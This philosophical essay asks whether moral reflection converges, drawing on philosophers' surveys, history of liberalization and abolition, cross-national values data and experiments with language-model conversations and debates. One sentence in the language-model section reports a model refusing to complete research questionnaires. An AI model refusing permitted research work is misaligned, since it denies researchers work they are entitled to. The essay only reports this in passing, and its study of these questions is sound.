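The political philosopher G. A. Cohen suspected that he held one of his views because of where he had studied. He writes in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000) that he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work in 1961, and that at Oxford he came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction. On this view, "all bachelors are unmarried" is true only because of what the words mean, while the truth of "all bachelors are untidy" also depends on the facts. Willard Van Orman Quine, who taught at Harvard, had attacked the distinction in a famous 1951 paper. Cohen noticed that most people of his generation who had studied at Oxford accepted the distinction, while most who had studied at Harvard rejected it.

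Students at both universities could read Quine's paper and the reply that two Oxford philosophers, Paul Grice and Peter Strawson, published in 1956. So Cohen couldn't tell himself that he had heard a decisive argument unknown at Harvard. He believed that he would have rejected the distinction if he had gone there, and this disturbed him, but he went on accepting it. He also wasn't willing to say that everyone who holds a belief of this kind is irrational, although he couldn't find a satisfying answer to the argument that they are.

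Roger White replied in 2010 that learning what caused a belief needn't be a reason to abandon it. Cohen already knew that intelligent people with the same evidence disagreed with him, so the story about Oxford may add little. This seems right about what Cohen should believe, but it doesn't make his reflection less path dependent. If he was right about what would have happened at Harvard, two versions of the same person with access to the same arguments would have reached opposite conclusions without either making an obvious mistake.

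The division seems to have faded since. In the 2009 survey, 65% of philosophers accepted the distinction and 27% rejected it. Working in Britain had a correlation of 0.115 with accepting it, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That is roughly the correlation there would be if, leaving out people who took neither side, 81% of philosophers in Britain and 68% of those elsewhere accepted the distinction. Bourget and Chalmers list this figure by where people now work, but say correlations with where they got their doctorates were fairly similar. In their 2020 survey, the distinction was no longer among the questions most strongly linked to place of study.

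Meanwhile, a new local view had appeared. In 2020, philosophers with British doctorates were more likely than others (a correlation of 0.20) to think that knowledge has no analysis, meaning that it can't be broken down into parts such as truth, belief and justification. The best-known defender of this view, Timothy Williamson, held a chair at Oxford from 2000. So differences between schools may shrink on old questions while new differences appear. If moral philosophy is similar, philosophers could settle each disagreement in turn and still never agree about everything at once.

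None of this proves that studying somewhere changes people's views. Students choose departments partly because they like the work done there, and departments choose students. Someone who suspected that knowledge has no analysis had a good reason to apply to Oxford. Cohen's case is slightly better evidence, because he says he might as easily have gone to Harvard, but he had only his own judgment about what he would have believed there.

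### Advisers and their students

An adviser could affect a student's views more than a university does, since the two may argue every week for five years. But no published study seems to measure how often philosophers share their advisers' views, let alone separate influence from selection. The Academic Family Tree, an online project, records who supervised whom in many fields, including philosophy, and some respondents to the surveys agreed to make their answers public. A researcher could match these records with the public answers to see whether students agree with their own advisers more than with other philosophers from the same department and decade.

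So far there are only anecdotes about whether philosophers come to share their supervisors' views, and there are examples on both sides. Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill wrote their dissertations under Rawls and became leading Kantians, as one might expect. David Lewis wrote his at Harvard under Quine, then defended the analytic/synthetic distinction, which Quine rejected, in the resulting book, *Convention* (1969). Anyone who knows the profession can add examples of either kind, so they show very little about what usually happens.

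### Personality and thinking style

In *The psychology of philosophy*, Yaden and Anderson (2021) tested whether psychological traits predict philosophers' views. They emailed 3,683 people at leading departments and also advertised the survey online. The final sample was 314 philosophers, of whom 264 were professors. Participants answered the 30 questions from 2009 and took a set of short psychological tests. Because each trait could be related to any of 70 answers, Yaden and Anderson applied a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

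None of the five standard personality traits, which include extraversion and conscientiousness, predicted any view after this correction, and neither did age, gender or income. But with 314 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to pass the test, and a true correlation of 0.12 would do so only about one time in ten. The result is therefore evidence against a large influence of personality on philosophers' views, but it doesn't rule out several small ones.

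Some links did survive:

- Philosophers who were more interested in numerical information were more likely to be consequentialists (0.22) and less likely to be virtue ethicists (−0.25).
- Those who had used psychedelic drugs were less likely to be moral realists (−0.21).
- Those who reported a profound religious experience were much more likely to be theists (0.63) and somewhat more likely to be moral realists (0.21).

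The correlation of 0.22 between interest in numbers and consequentialism accounts for about 5% of the variation. This would mean that very roughly a third of the philosophers with above-average interest in numbers are consequentialists, compared with slightly less than a fifth of the others. Skill with numbers and the tendency to think carefully were only weakly correlated with consequentialism (0.07 each). Yaden and Anderson had predicted the link with interest in numbers before collecting their data, which makes it more credible than the other links. They also ran regressions with more than thirty traits and background factors at once, but these predicted broad groups of views, such as realism in general. The regressions therefore don't show whether the link with consequentialism would remain after the same controls. Nobody has yet repeated the study on another large sample of philosophers.

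Yaden and Anderson measured careful thinking with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. For example, if five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long do a hundred machines take to make a hundred widgets? The answer is five minutes, but many people say a hundred. In *Philosophical Temperament* (2010), Livengood, Sytsma and colleagues studied more than 4,000 people and found that philosophers are more reflective than others with the same amount of education. They couldn't tell whether philosophy makes people reflective or attracts people who already are, and suggested following the same people over time to find out.

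Byrd (2023), in *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, tested whether more reflective people hold different philosophical views. He ran two studies, one of them preregistered, with a total of 1,299 participants, including philosophers and laypeople. Many philosophical opinions correlated with scores on reflection tests, but most of these correlations were no longer detectable after he controlled for factors such as education, personality, age and gender. The few that remained concerned religion, science and language, and none concerned a choice between moral theories. For example, less reflective people were more likely to believe in God, and more reflective people were more likely to think that science reveals the fundamental nature of the world.

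If careful thinking led people towards one moral theory, the philosophers who scored best on the three trick arithmetic questions should favor that theory, and there is little sign that they do. But these questions are a poor measure of philosophical skill. Professional philosophers also tend to do well on them, which leaves little room for differences to show, and some will have seen the questions before.

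### Intuitions and considered views

Personality has been more clearly related to people's first reactions to thought experiments. In 2009 Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely gave students a story about someone whose actions were fully determined by earlier events, and asked whether he acted freely and was responsible. More extraverted students were more likely to say yes, as compatibilists about free will would. When Feltz and Cokely pooled the later studies in 2019, they still found a modest link. Geoffrey Holtzman reported in 2013 that even among people with philosophy doctorates, neuroticism was related to answers to the trolley problem.

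By contrast, Yaden and Anderson found no such link between extraversion and what philosophers believe about free will. The studies differ in too many ways to establish why. Feltz and Cokely asked students about a story, whereas Yaden and Anderson asked professionals about a theory, measured extraversion with only two questions and used a strict threshold for statistical significance. Temperament may influence a person's first reaction, and years of argument may then remove that influence. A better test of this explanation would measure the same people's personality and opinions in their first philosophy course and again twenty years later.

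### What a correlation with a trait could mean

If interest in numbers is correlated with consequentialism, there are at least three possible explanations, and they have different implications for whether reflection converges.

People who like numbers may start out with consequentialist intuitions because adding up benefits seems natural to them, and further reflection might remove this difference in starting points. Or they may reflect differently, for instance by caring more about having a simple theory. In Freivogel's simulations, a difference like this was enough to lead two people with the same initial judgments to different endpoints, and more reflection of the same kind wouldn't have brought them to agree. Or someone may become a consequentialist first, which gives her reason to start reading about the cost-effectiveness of charities, and she may come to enjoy statistics as a result.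 In that case, her liking for numbers wouldn't explain why she holds the view.

A survey taken at one time gives the same correlation in all three cases. Controlling for more traits doesn't distinguish the cases and can mislead. For example, if reflective people change their minds through philosophical training, controlling for training will hide a real effect of being reflective.

### Whether philosophers are near the end

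A natural reply to this evidence is that philosophers have hardly begun to reflect on values. Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* by observing that few people had studied ethics free of religious belief, and that they had not been doing so for long. He thought it too early to predict whether they would agree as mathematicians do. A philosopher may have a career of forty years, which is too short to consider every argument in her subject, and she spends part of it teaching and defending her early work. Her reputation may also depend on not changing her mind. With more time and less pressure to defend her views, she might reach quite different values.

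This is a good reason not to infer from the surveys that reflection has many endpoints, but the surveys do count against rapid convergence under present conditions. If disagreement about moral theory halved every fifty years, the chance that two philosophers disagree would have fallen from 65% to about 56% over the eleven years between the surveys. Among those who answered both, it rose from 65% to 66%. If disagreement halved every five hundred years, the expected fall would be about one point, which a survey of this size couldn't detect. Someone who expects convergence therefore has to expect it to be slow, or to require conditions that philosophers don't have.

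The reply also applies to agreement. If philosophers are near the beginning, their present consensus against capital punishment may be as temporary as their disagreement about consequentialism. Bourget and Chalmers say it isn't clear whether philosophy tends to converge to the truth, so they don't offer their results as a guide to which views are correct.

### When an adviser leaves unexpectedly

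Researchers can use accidents to separate advisers' influence on students from students' selection of like-minded advisers, which surveys can't do. Suppose many students choose a department to work with particular advisers, and some of those advisers die or move away during the students' first year. The students who lost their advisers made the same kind of choice as those who didn't, so the two groups should have had similar views when they arrived. If 60% of the students whose advisers stayed end up sharing their adviser's moral theory, and 58% of the other students end up sharing the theory of the adviser they lost, the agreement is mostly due to selection. If the second figure is 40%, advisers changed the views of about one student in five.

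In a 2010 study of mathematics, Fabian Waldinger used a shock of this kind, the Nazi government's dismissal of professors, to estimate how much good advisers helped their doctoral students' careers. In philosophy, the main obstacle would be finding enough students. Researchers would need about 100 students in each group to detect a difference between 60% and 40%, and nearly 400 in each to detect one between 60% and 50%. They would have to combine decades of records from many departments, exclude advisers who moved for reasons connected with their students' views, and track students who followed their adviser or gave up philosophy.

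A difference soon after graduation would show only that advisers influence their students' early views. To learn whether that influence lasts, researchers would have to ask both groups again after fifteen and thirty years. If the gap closed, the former students would be overcoming an arbitrary effect of their training. If it stayed the same while both groups kept reading and arguing, Cohen would have had good reason to think that studying at Harvard would have changed his mind permanently.

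## Whether the values of societies have moved together

A society can revise its values for centuries, while a philosopher has perhaps forty years, because each generation starts from the views of the one before. If many societies began with different values and now hold similar ones, long reflection may make values converge. But the similarity would be good evidence of this only if the societies reached it independently and through reflection.

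### The liberal trend

*A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Huemer 2016) argues that most of the world has been moving towards liberal values. Huemer uses "liberal" broadly, for the view that people are moral equals, that each person's dignity deserves respect, and that gratuitous violence and coercion are wrong. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. By modern standards the world had no democracies in 1800, and now about half of all countries are democratic. Slavery is illegal everywhere. Huemer can hardly think of an issue on which attitudes became less liberal.

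His explanation is that liberal values are correct and that people have some ability to see this. In any period, a few people notice some of their society's moral mistakes, though they rarely get far from the views they grew up with. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but would not tolerate atheists. Such people tend to argue well and have influence, so they change their society's values a little, and the next reformers start from there. If Huemer is right, societies with many different starting values would move toward liberal ones, and they could get there without anyone working out all the changes in advance.

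Huemer considers several rival explanations. Genes change too slowly to explain why Americans abandoned racial segregation within a few decades. If personal wealth made people liberal, past aristocrats should have been the most liberal, but they were usually the oppressors. He also doubts that each change had its own local cause, because unrelated causes are unlikely to produce changes that all fit one moral outlook.

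But the changes may be related. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown says the nineteenth-century idea of women's rights came directly out of the campaign against slavery, and that the American civil rights movement made gay rights more likely. If each movement makes the next more likely, a society's values will come to fit together whether or not the first movement was right.

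Hopster, in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies to Huemer that the historical record makes more sense if there are no moral truths independent of people's attitudes. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest three other explanations. Liberalization may be a single trend that happened to start in the West and spread, liberal societies may do better in industrial economies, or countries may conform because this makes trade easier and war less likely. Huemer's point about aristocrats doesn't address any of these. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with modern values will naturally think history has moved in the right direction. They also mention factory farms, which did not exist in 1900 and now kill more than 70 billion land animals a year. Huemer could answer that technology changed and attitudes didn't,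 but the growth of factory farming is still odd if societies reliably correct their moral mistakes.

### Whether abolition had to happen

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was contingent, meaning that it depended on a few specific actions. He first rejects the idea, which he traces to Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), that slavery was already dying for economic reasons. Shortly before abolition, Britain's colonies produced more sugar than the rest of the world combined. Freeing the slaves raised the price of sugar in Britain by about half, and the government paid slave owners £20 million, or 40% of the Treasury's annual spending. From 1807 to 1867, Britain spent almost 2% of its national income each year enforcing the ban on the slave trade.

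MacAskill says that independent antislavery movements in several countries would be strong evidence that the spread of liberal ideas would have ended slavery anyway, but he doesn't find them. Even in France, the most promising case, Jacques Pierre Brissot founded an abolitionist society after a visit to London inspired him, and Napoleon reversed the country's first abolition law after eight years.

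MacAskill relies heavily on Brown, who thinks the American Revolution gave Britons an unusual reason to campaign against slavery. The Revolution made slavery a political issue and left the empire with a smaller plantation lobby. Brown says nobody can prove or disprove what would have happened without the campaign. He thinks an organized movement was unlikely to appear, but that once it did, some law against the slave trade or slavery became far more likely.

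A lasting campaign to ban slavery began only once in history, which the notes to the 80,000 Hours interview describe as a big clue. The lack of a second campaign is weaker evidence than it seems, because the British one spread so widely that it left little opportunity for an independent one later. The thousands of years before it without a campaign are better evidence that one was unlikely, unless something about the eighteenth century had raised the chances.

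Wyman-McCarthy (2023) writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. Historians disagree more about what caused that opposition. Research in the 1970s disproved Williams's claim that the colonies had become unprofitable, but his emphasis on free-market ideology remained influential for longer. *What We Owe the Past*, a critique of MacAskill in the journal *Logos*, accuses him of dismissing Williams too quickly and treating moral and economic causes as separate. Schliesser (2022) objects in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* that MacAskill credits moral campaigners such as the Quaker Benjamin Lay and neglects revolution, war and the payments to slave owners.

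Voting records partly support the critics. Members of Parliament were more likely to vote for abolition if more of their constituents owned slaves in colonies that had revolts, apparently because the revolts made slaves a worse investment. A member who changed his vote for this reason was not reflecting on whether slavery was wrong.

Even if abolition was contingent, perhaps only its date was. In 1824 the abolitionist Fowell Buxton would reportedly have been satisfied to see slavery end within seventy years. If Britain would have abolished it in the 1890s without the early campaign, the two histories reach the same endpoint at different times. If slavery would still be legal today without the campaign, the two histories may have different endpoints, or the slower one may not have reached its endpoint yet, and the historical record can't show which. Either way, if Brown is right about women's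 rights, the accidents that started the abolition campaign in the 1780s also affected many later changes in values.

### Survey answers from 76 countries

The World Values Survey has questioned people around the world since 1981, with a new sample in each country for each round. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries, collected up to 2022, to test whether national values are converging. For each of 40 questions, they calculated every country's average answer and measured the spread of those averages.

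The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most on questions about personal freedom and obedience, rising by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61% for euthanasia. Rich Western countries moved away from the rest of the world, while countries in the same region became more alike. Some of their examples show the gaps widening (the scales run from 0, never justifiable, to 1):

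| Question | Countries | Earlier answers | Later answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | Canada, Hong Kong | 0.49, 0.29 | 0.74, 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Is divorce justifiable? | Australia, Pakistan | 0.45, 0.10 | 0.74, 0.15 | 0.35 to 0.59 |
| Should children learn obedience? | Australia, Pakistan | 39%, 32% | 18%, 49% | 7 to 31 points |

Growing wealth doesn't explain the first row, since income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020.

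These results don't refute Huemer. People in Canada and Hong Kong moved in the same direction, and he could say that the Canadians are ahead. The scale stops at 1, so the gap must close eventually if both keep moving toward it. Two chains can also move apart at first under a rule with only one endpoint, as happened with the logistic map. And the spread grew mostly in the earlier surveys and then leveled off. The answers about obedience are harder for him to explain, because Australians and Pakistanis moved in opposite directions.

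### How many separate histories there are

Whether their values are converging or diverging, the 76 countries influence one another, so they can't be treated as independent cases. Britain used treaties, bribes and its navy to make other countries give up the slave trade. The Mormon church dropped polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Germany and Japan became democracies after losing the Second World War.

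A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If n countries have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their average is about as informative as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent countries. For 76 countries, that is about two independent countries if the correlation is 0.5, and only about nine even if it is 0.1.

People may copy a foreign idea after reflection, because they find the arguments for it convincing. The idea's spread then shows that the arguments persuade people in many cultures, but not that people in each culture would have thought of them, or would have found them convincing if they had heard other arguments first.

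Agreement between societies that had no contact would be better evidence that values converge. The peoples of the Americas and Eurasia lived apart for more than ten thousand years before 1492, and many on both sides kept slaves. MacAskill reports that several rulers in China tried to restrict or abolish slavery, but it came back under later dynasties. The best example of independent agreement in this history is therefore the keeping of slaves, probably because powerful people everywhere could gain by owning others, which has little to do with reflection.

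### Why present agreement might not last

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, come to the right view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. The motive they mean is wanting whatever is best, even if it turns out to be unexpected. Marta has this motive if she would stop worrying about pigs on learning that her concern was a mistake, but not if she simply wants pigs to live well.

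Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people today can agree that they are good even if their values differ. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only satisfied preferences will both want to cure malaria. With far more advanced technology, the first might create beings in constant bliss who have hardly any preferences, an outcome the second might find nearly worthless. They agreed only because neither could get exactly what they wanted. People also have reasons to conform at present, since those with unusual moral views can lose friends and business.

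MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people have barely begun to reflect. If two people set out from the same spot in directions that differ by one degree, they will be only 17 centimeters apart after 10 meters, but 2.8 kilometers apart after 100 miles. This analogy is a good reason not to rely on present agreement, but it isn't evidence that people will diverge, because nothing guides the walkers' steps. If both were heading for the same tower, walking further would bring them together.

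Their main argument against convergence applies whether or not there are moral truths. If there are, they may be so strange that people who learned them would not want to act on them. If there are none, reflection involves too many open choices for everyone to make the same ones. Even two people who want to maximize happiness would have to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds nobody has had yet.

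Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people might choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do. People might also ignore the conclusions that long reflection would lead them to. For example, a woman who learned that after countless years of thought she would see no reason to favor her partner over a stranger would probably still buy him a birthday present.

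MacAskill and Moorhouse count even fairly small disagreements as failures, because they believe that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. People could fall short of this very strict standard and still agree to prevent torture or extinction. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in partial agreement combined with trade. For example, one group could shape the Milky Way to its liking while another used all the other galaxies within reach.

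### Hanson on change without correction

The economist Robin Hanson worries more about whether anything corrects cultures' mistakes than about whether cultures agree. He argues that the world once had many small cultures, and those whose values served them badly tended to starve, lose wars or join more successful neighbors. Today, he says, cultures are fewer and larger, wealth and peace protect them from the consequences of their mistakes, and activists and fashions change values faster than before. In the error calculation for Marta, these changes would lower c and raise e. His main example is falling birth rates, which may eventually shrink any culture that keeps its present values.

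Huemer's 2016 paper predates Hanson's argument but contains a possible reply to it. Huemer says that liberalization doesn't look like a random walk, because it has kept the same direction for centuries, affected nearly every society, and changed attitudes on many issues in ways that fit together. This counts against aimless drift, but Hanson can accept that values have a direction, because they can move steadily one way, as under the rule x → 1.1x, with nothing to stop them going too far.

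The survey results also pose a problem for the idea that cultures are merging. Hanson's own post about them, *World Value Drift*, notes that national values diverged overall. But they became more similar within regions, and a few large regional cultures would still give selection less variation to act on than thousands of small ones.

A stronger reply is that the old process corrected cultures only for survival and growth. For thousands of years it favored many cultures that kept slaves and glorified conquest, so losing it wouldn't necessarily make values worse by standards people would accept on reflection. Hanson can answer that values that don't survive can't guide anyone for long. He thinks that if birth rates stay low, insular religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, may eventually replace today's dominant cultures. The world might then converge on these groups' values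 without anyone outside them changing their mind.

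## Experiments that perturb simulated moral reflection

A researcher can easily save a conversation with a language model (a program that writes by predicting the next piece of text), change one sentence and let the model continue both versions. This is impossible with history, where we can't remove one pamphlet from the 1780s and see whether Britain still abolishes slavery. Nobody seems to have published a test like this on a model's long chain of moral reflection, but several experiments since 2024 have done parts of it, mostly with small or older models.

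In an early related experiment, Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson (2022) had a language model revise its own beliefs. They first trained it on texts by simulated authors, each with consistent beliefs. The model learned the majority view on each sentence, and these views contradicted one another. Betz and Richardson then repeatedly trained it on inferences from its own beliefs, which removed many of the contradictions. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) develops a related idea for newer models and links reflective equilibrium to greater accuracy, but moral questions have no known answers against which to measure accuracy.

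### Conversations that nobody steers

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a system card, a report on a new model's behavior, for Claude Opus 4. Its researchers had connected two copies of the model and given them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In at least 90% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the 30th turn most conversations had become spiritual or poetic, with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji and blank turns. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations the researchers analyzed, about 96 times in each. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

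Some conversations reach the state from very different starting points. In tests that gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of conversations reached it within 50 turns. But when the copies could end their conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase. The endpoint may therefore depend on the copies having to keep talking when they have little left to say.

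In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one copy in favor and one against. They converted each reply into 384 numbers that represent its content and style, then subtracted the average for its topic. By this measure, the debates began in the same region, but each model's debates moved towards a different one. When different models debated each other, Claude Haiku's partners became more like it, for example by commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easy to influence.

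Ko and Geiping measured how separate the regions were by dividing the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's endpoints. This ratio is above 1 for any two sets of scattered points, and it is 2 for two sets with the same center and the same spread. The eight models scored from 1.5 to 4.1, and only four scored above 2. Their repeated runs are better evidence, because they ended in similar regions with three different random seeds and when neither copy had a side to defend.

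### Chains of rewriting

If one model's output becomes the next model's input, small biases can accumulate. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of 50 steps. At each step, a model had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They ran five chains for each combination of six models, three instructions and 20 starting texts, or 1,800 chains in total. Toxic texts quickly became harmless, while the average length rose with some models and fell with others. The pull towards common endpoints was strongest when the instructions left the most freedom, and moral reflection also leaves a lot of freedom.

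To locate an attractor, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial score:

final = I + s × initial

If s is between −1 and 1, applying the line repeatedly leads to I/(1 − s). This is the attractor's position, and its strength is 1 − s. For example, if I = 0.3 and s = 0.4, the attractor is at 0.5 and has a strength of 0.6.

This method can miss a second basin. With the two Llama 3 models, the final positivity scores formed two clusters, which one straight line can't represent. Suppose starting scores are spread evenly from −2 to +2, and chains that start above zero end at +1 while those that start below zero end at −1. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.75 and passes through zero, so the method gives a weak attractor at 0, even though 0 is the border between the two basins and no chain ends there.

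Chains can also settle into a cycle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row. Each paraphrase came to resemble the one two steps earlier. For English sentences, this similarity ranged from 0.60 with Llama3-70B to 0.86 with Qwen2.5-7B, where 1 means an exact repeat. The cycle persisted when the researchers alternated between four models or four versions of the instructions. It also appeared in other tasks that can be undone, such as translating a text back and forth. These cycles were in wording, since the models were told to keep the meaning. But someone who read only every second paraphrase would have thought the text had stopped changing, and researchers studying values could make the same mistake if they asked their questions only at every second step.

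*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) contains the chains most like philosophical reflection. Each chain began with a simple definition of a concept such as friend, expert or lying. One model proposed a counterexample, another repaired the definition, and this continued for up to 50 rounds. In 120 chains that mixed models from three companies, the rated accuracy of the definitions rose slightly over the first two rounds and then stopped rising. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95, mostly by listing special cases. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%, so most of the later repairs were responses to invalid counterexamples.

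In separate chains of ten rounds with Claude Opus 4.5, some parts of a definition stayed in place while others came and went. The requirement that an expert understand principles, rather than just know facts, changed status about four times per chain. Few counterexamples in late rounds were valid, but the definitions kept changing because the models couldn't tell good objections from bad ones. The low rate of valid counterexamples therefore doesn't mean the definitions were near an endpoint. In the earlier error calculation, these chains had a low c and kept adding new errors.

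### Values after many turns

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, measured how models' answers to questions about human nature, truth, morality and the purpose of life change after long conversations. For each of seven models, they ran five 60-message conversations between copies of the model, and four of the models reached the spiritual state. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the questionnaires, so the questionnaire results cover the other six models. After a conversation, these models were more likely to endorse moral relativism and the view that truth is relative, and less likely to explain the world in mechanistic terms. The shift towards moral relativism happened whether or not a conversation became spiritual.

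If every model moves the same distance in the same direction, they end up as far apart as before, so a shared shift is not convergence. On a separate questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe and alive, the models moved towards typical human answers but largely kept the same order relative to one another. The researchers gave the longer worldview survey after only one conversation per model, so the results don't show whether a model would give the same answers after a second conversation.

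Other studies instructed a model to hold particular values and tracked how they changed. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), researchers told a model at the first turn to be very benevolent or the reverse, then asked it 100 questions in random order, and repeated this 50 times for each condition. Both instructions gradually lost their influence, and the answers drifted towards neutral. *Model vs. User* (2026) reports that the values models express change over a conversation even when nobody steers them, and that an instructed value often gives way to the model's default. In these experiments, two chains with opposite instructions would move closer together. This may happen only because an instruction matters less as more text follows it, and not because reflection leads both chains into a single basin.

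### Moral debates

The outcome of a debate between models can depend on which model speaks first. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had models debate who was to blame in 1,000 disputed personal dilemmas from Reddit. They ran more than 30,000 debates of up to four rounds.

When GPT-4.1 and its opponent answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict during the debate in only 0.6% to 3.1% of dilemmas. When they took turns, it often adopted the verdict the other model had just given. The two agreed in the first round in nearly 90% of debates when Claude 3.7 Sonnet spoke first, but in only about 40% when GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4.1's apparent susceptibility to influence therefore depended on the debate format.

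The rules can also produce agreement. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), three agents debated moral dilemmas on behalf of different people affected. After three rounds of ordinary debate with a fixed list of actions, 6% of debates ended in full agreement. When the researchers combined the agents' demands into one proposal and allowed only a yes or no vote on it, 95% did. Because the voting procedure caused this rise, it is weak evidence that the agents' values converged, though they may have found a good compromise.

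### Attempts to measure growing differences

*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) reports the closest experiment so far to a test of sensitive dependence. Committees of five agents discussed 12 policy questions, such as how to pay for health care, for 20 rounds. After each round, every agent stated its preferences among three options. The researchers wrote 20 versions of each question that differed only in wording or formatting, and ran them on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with all randomness removed.

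Exact repeats produced identical discussions. Slightly rewording a question made preferences move apart over the rounds on nearly all the policy questions, and often changed the final recommendation. The wording usually mattered less when the agents judged the question on their own, so discussion amplified existing differences.

They also ran commercial models whose output varies slightly even with identical input. To measure how fast runs separated, they fitted a line to the logarithm of the average distance between them over rounds 3 to 20. The slope works like a Lyapunov exponent:

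| Committee on the health care question | Slope per round | Growth over 17 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
| Several models, no roles | 0.095 | 5 times |
| Several models, assigned roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

A positive slope doesn't establish exponential growth. Random walks that start together also separate, and a line fitted over the same rounds would have a slope of about 0.05. Two of the four committees have slopes close to that. Shimao and colleagues describe their slopes as practical measures of instability and don't claim to have proved chaos.

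A small disturbance can change the text of a simulated discussion without changing the values it expresses. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) slightly disturbed a model's internal state while it was choosing a word. This changed the text that followed in 11.8% of 5,120 trials when two words were almost equally likely, and in none of 2,560 trials when one word was the clear favorite. They then continued 15 of the changed discussions to the end. The wording stayed different in all 15, but only four led to a change in any preference or decision, and only three ended with a different final decision.

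*Chaos in reason* (2026) describes a model reasoning step by step after a tiny change to its internal state. At first, the changed and unchanged versions choose the same words, and the hidden difference between them may even shrink. When they later choose different words, the difference jumps, which makes it hard to estimate a single exponent for its growth. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) avoids these jumps by feeding back an average of the possible next words instead of one chosen word. Its analysis suggests that small differences grow most easily when the model is undecided between words with very different meanings, and tend to die out when it is almost certain of the next word.

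### Setting up a perturbation experiment

These studies supply most of the parts for a test of moral reflection. A researcher could start with Marta's two arguments about meat and proceed as follows:

1. Start a chain. Give the model a list of principles and judgments about cases, followed by a long series of arguments. At each step it reads one argument, writes down what it makes of it, and revises the list.
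2. Save the chain at an early step and make an exact copy. Run both without any change first, to check that they produce identical text. Commercial models often fail this check, so the researcher needs a model that she can run on her own machine.
3. Change one thing in the copy. She could swap the order of the argument from pain and the argument from existence, replace one example, or paraphrase one sentence. If she swaps two arguments, she should start measuring only after both chains have heard both.
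4. Use the same random seed for both chains. A seed determines the random numbers with which the model picks among likely words. She should reset it at every step, because a chain that writes a longer answer uses more random numbers, and after that the two would no longer match.
5. Let both chains continue with the same later arguments.
6. Ask both the same questions at irregular intervals. Ask them in a temporary copy of each chain and then delete it, so that answering doesn't become part of the reflection.
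7. Run two kinds of comparison. Some pairs should be identical except for their seeds, and other chains should start from unrelated principles.

Pairs of runs that differ only in their random seeds show how much divergence comes from chance. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini for 30 steps, adding each output to the next input, and sorted the final texts into clusters. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Inserting a misleading passage of 400 tokens (about 300 words) raised this to about 67%. Without the undisturbed pairs for comparison, the passage's effect would have seemed about twice as large as it was.

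Comparing unrelated chains of reflection shows how far apart their endpoints could be. If two chains that differ in one paraphrase end up as far apart as chains that began with opposed principles, the paraphrase has in effect removed the influence of the starting point.

The researcher should also run a version in which each chain generates its own arguments. Two chains given the same arguments throughout may move together only because of that shared input. When each chain generates its own, a small early difference can also affect which arguments come up later.

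### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the questionnaire has 100 yes-or-no questions about animals, promises, punishment and population, and the distance between two chains is the share of questions they answer differently. The researcher runs 200 pairs in which one chain hears Marta's two arguments in reverse order. These are the invented results:

| Steps after the change | Average distance |
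|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.10 |

The distance grows eightfold in six steps, so it doubles every two steps. The exponent is (ln 8)/6, or about 0.35 per step. The distance then levels off at 0.10, where the average pair disagrees on ten questions.

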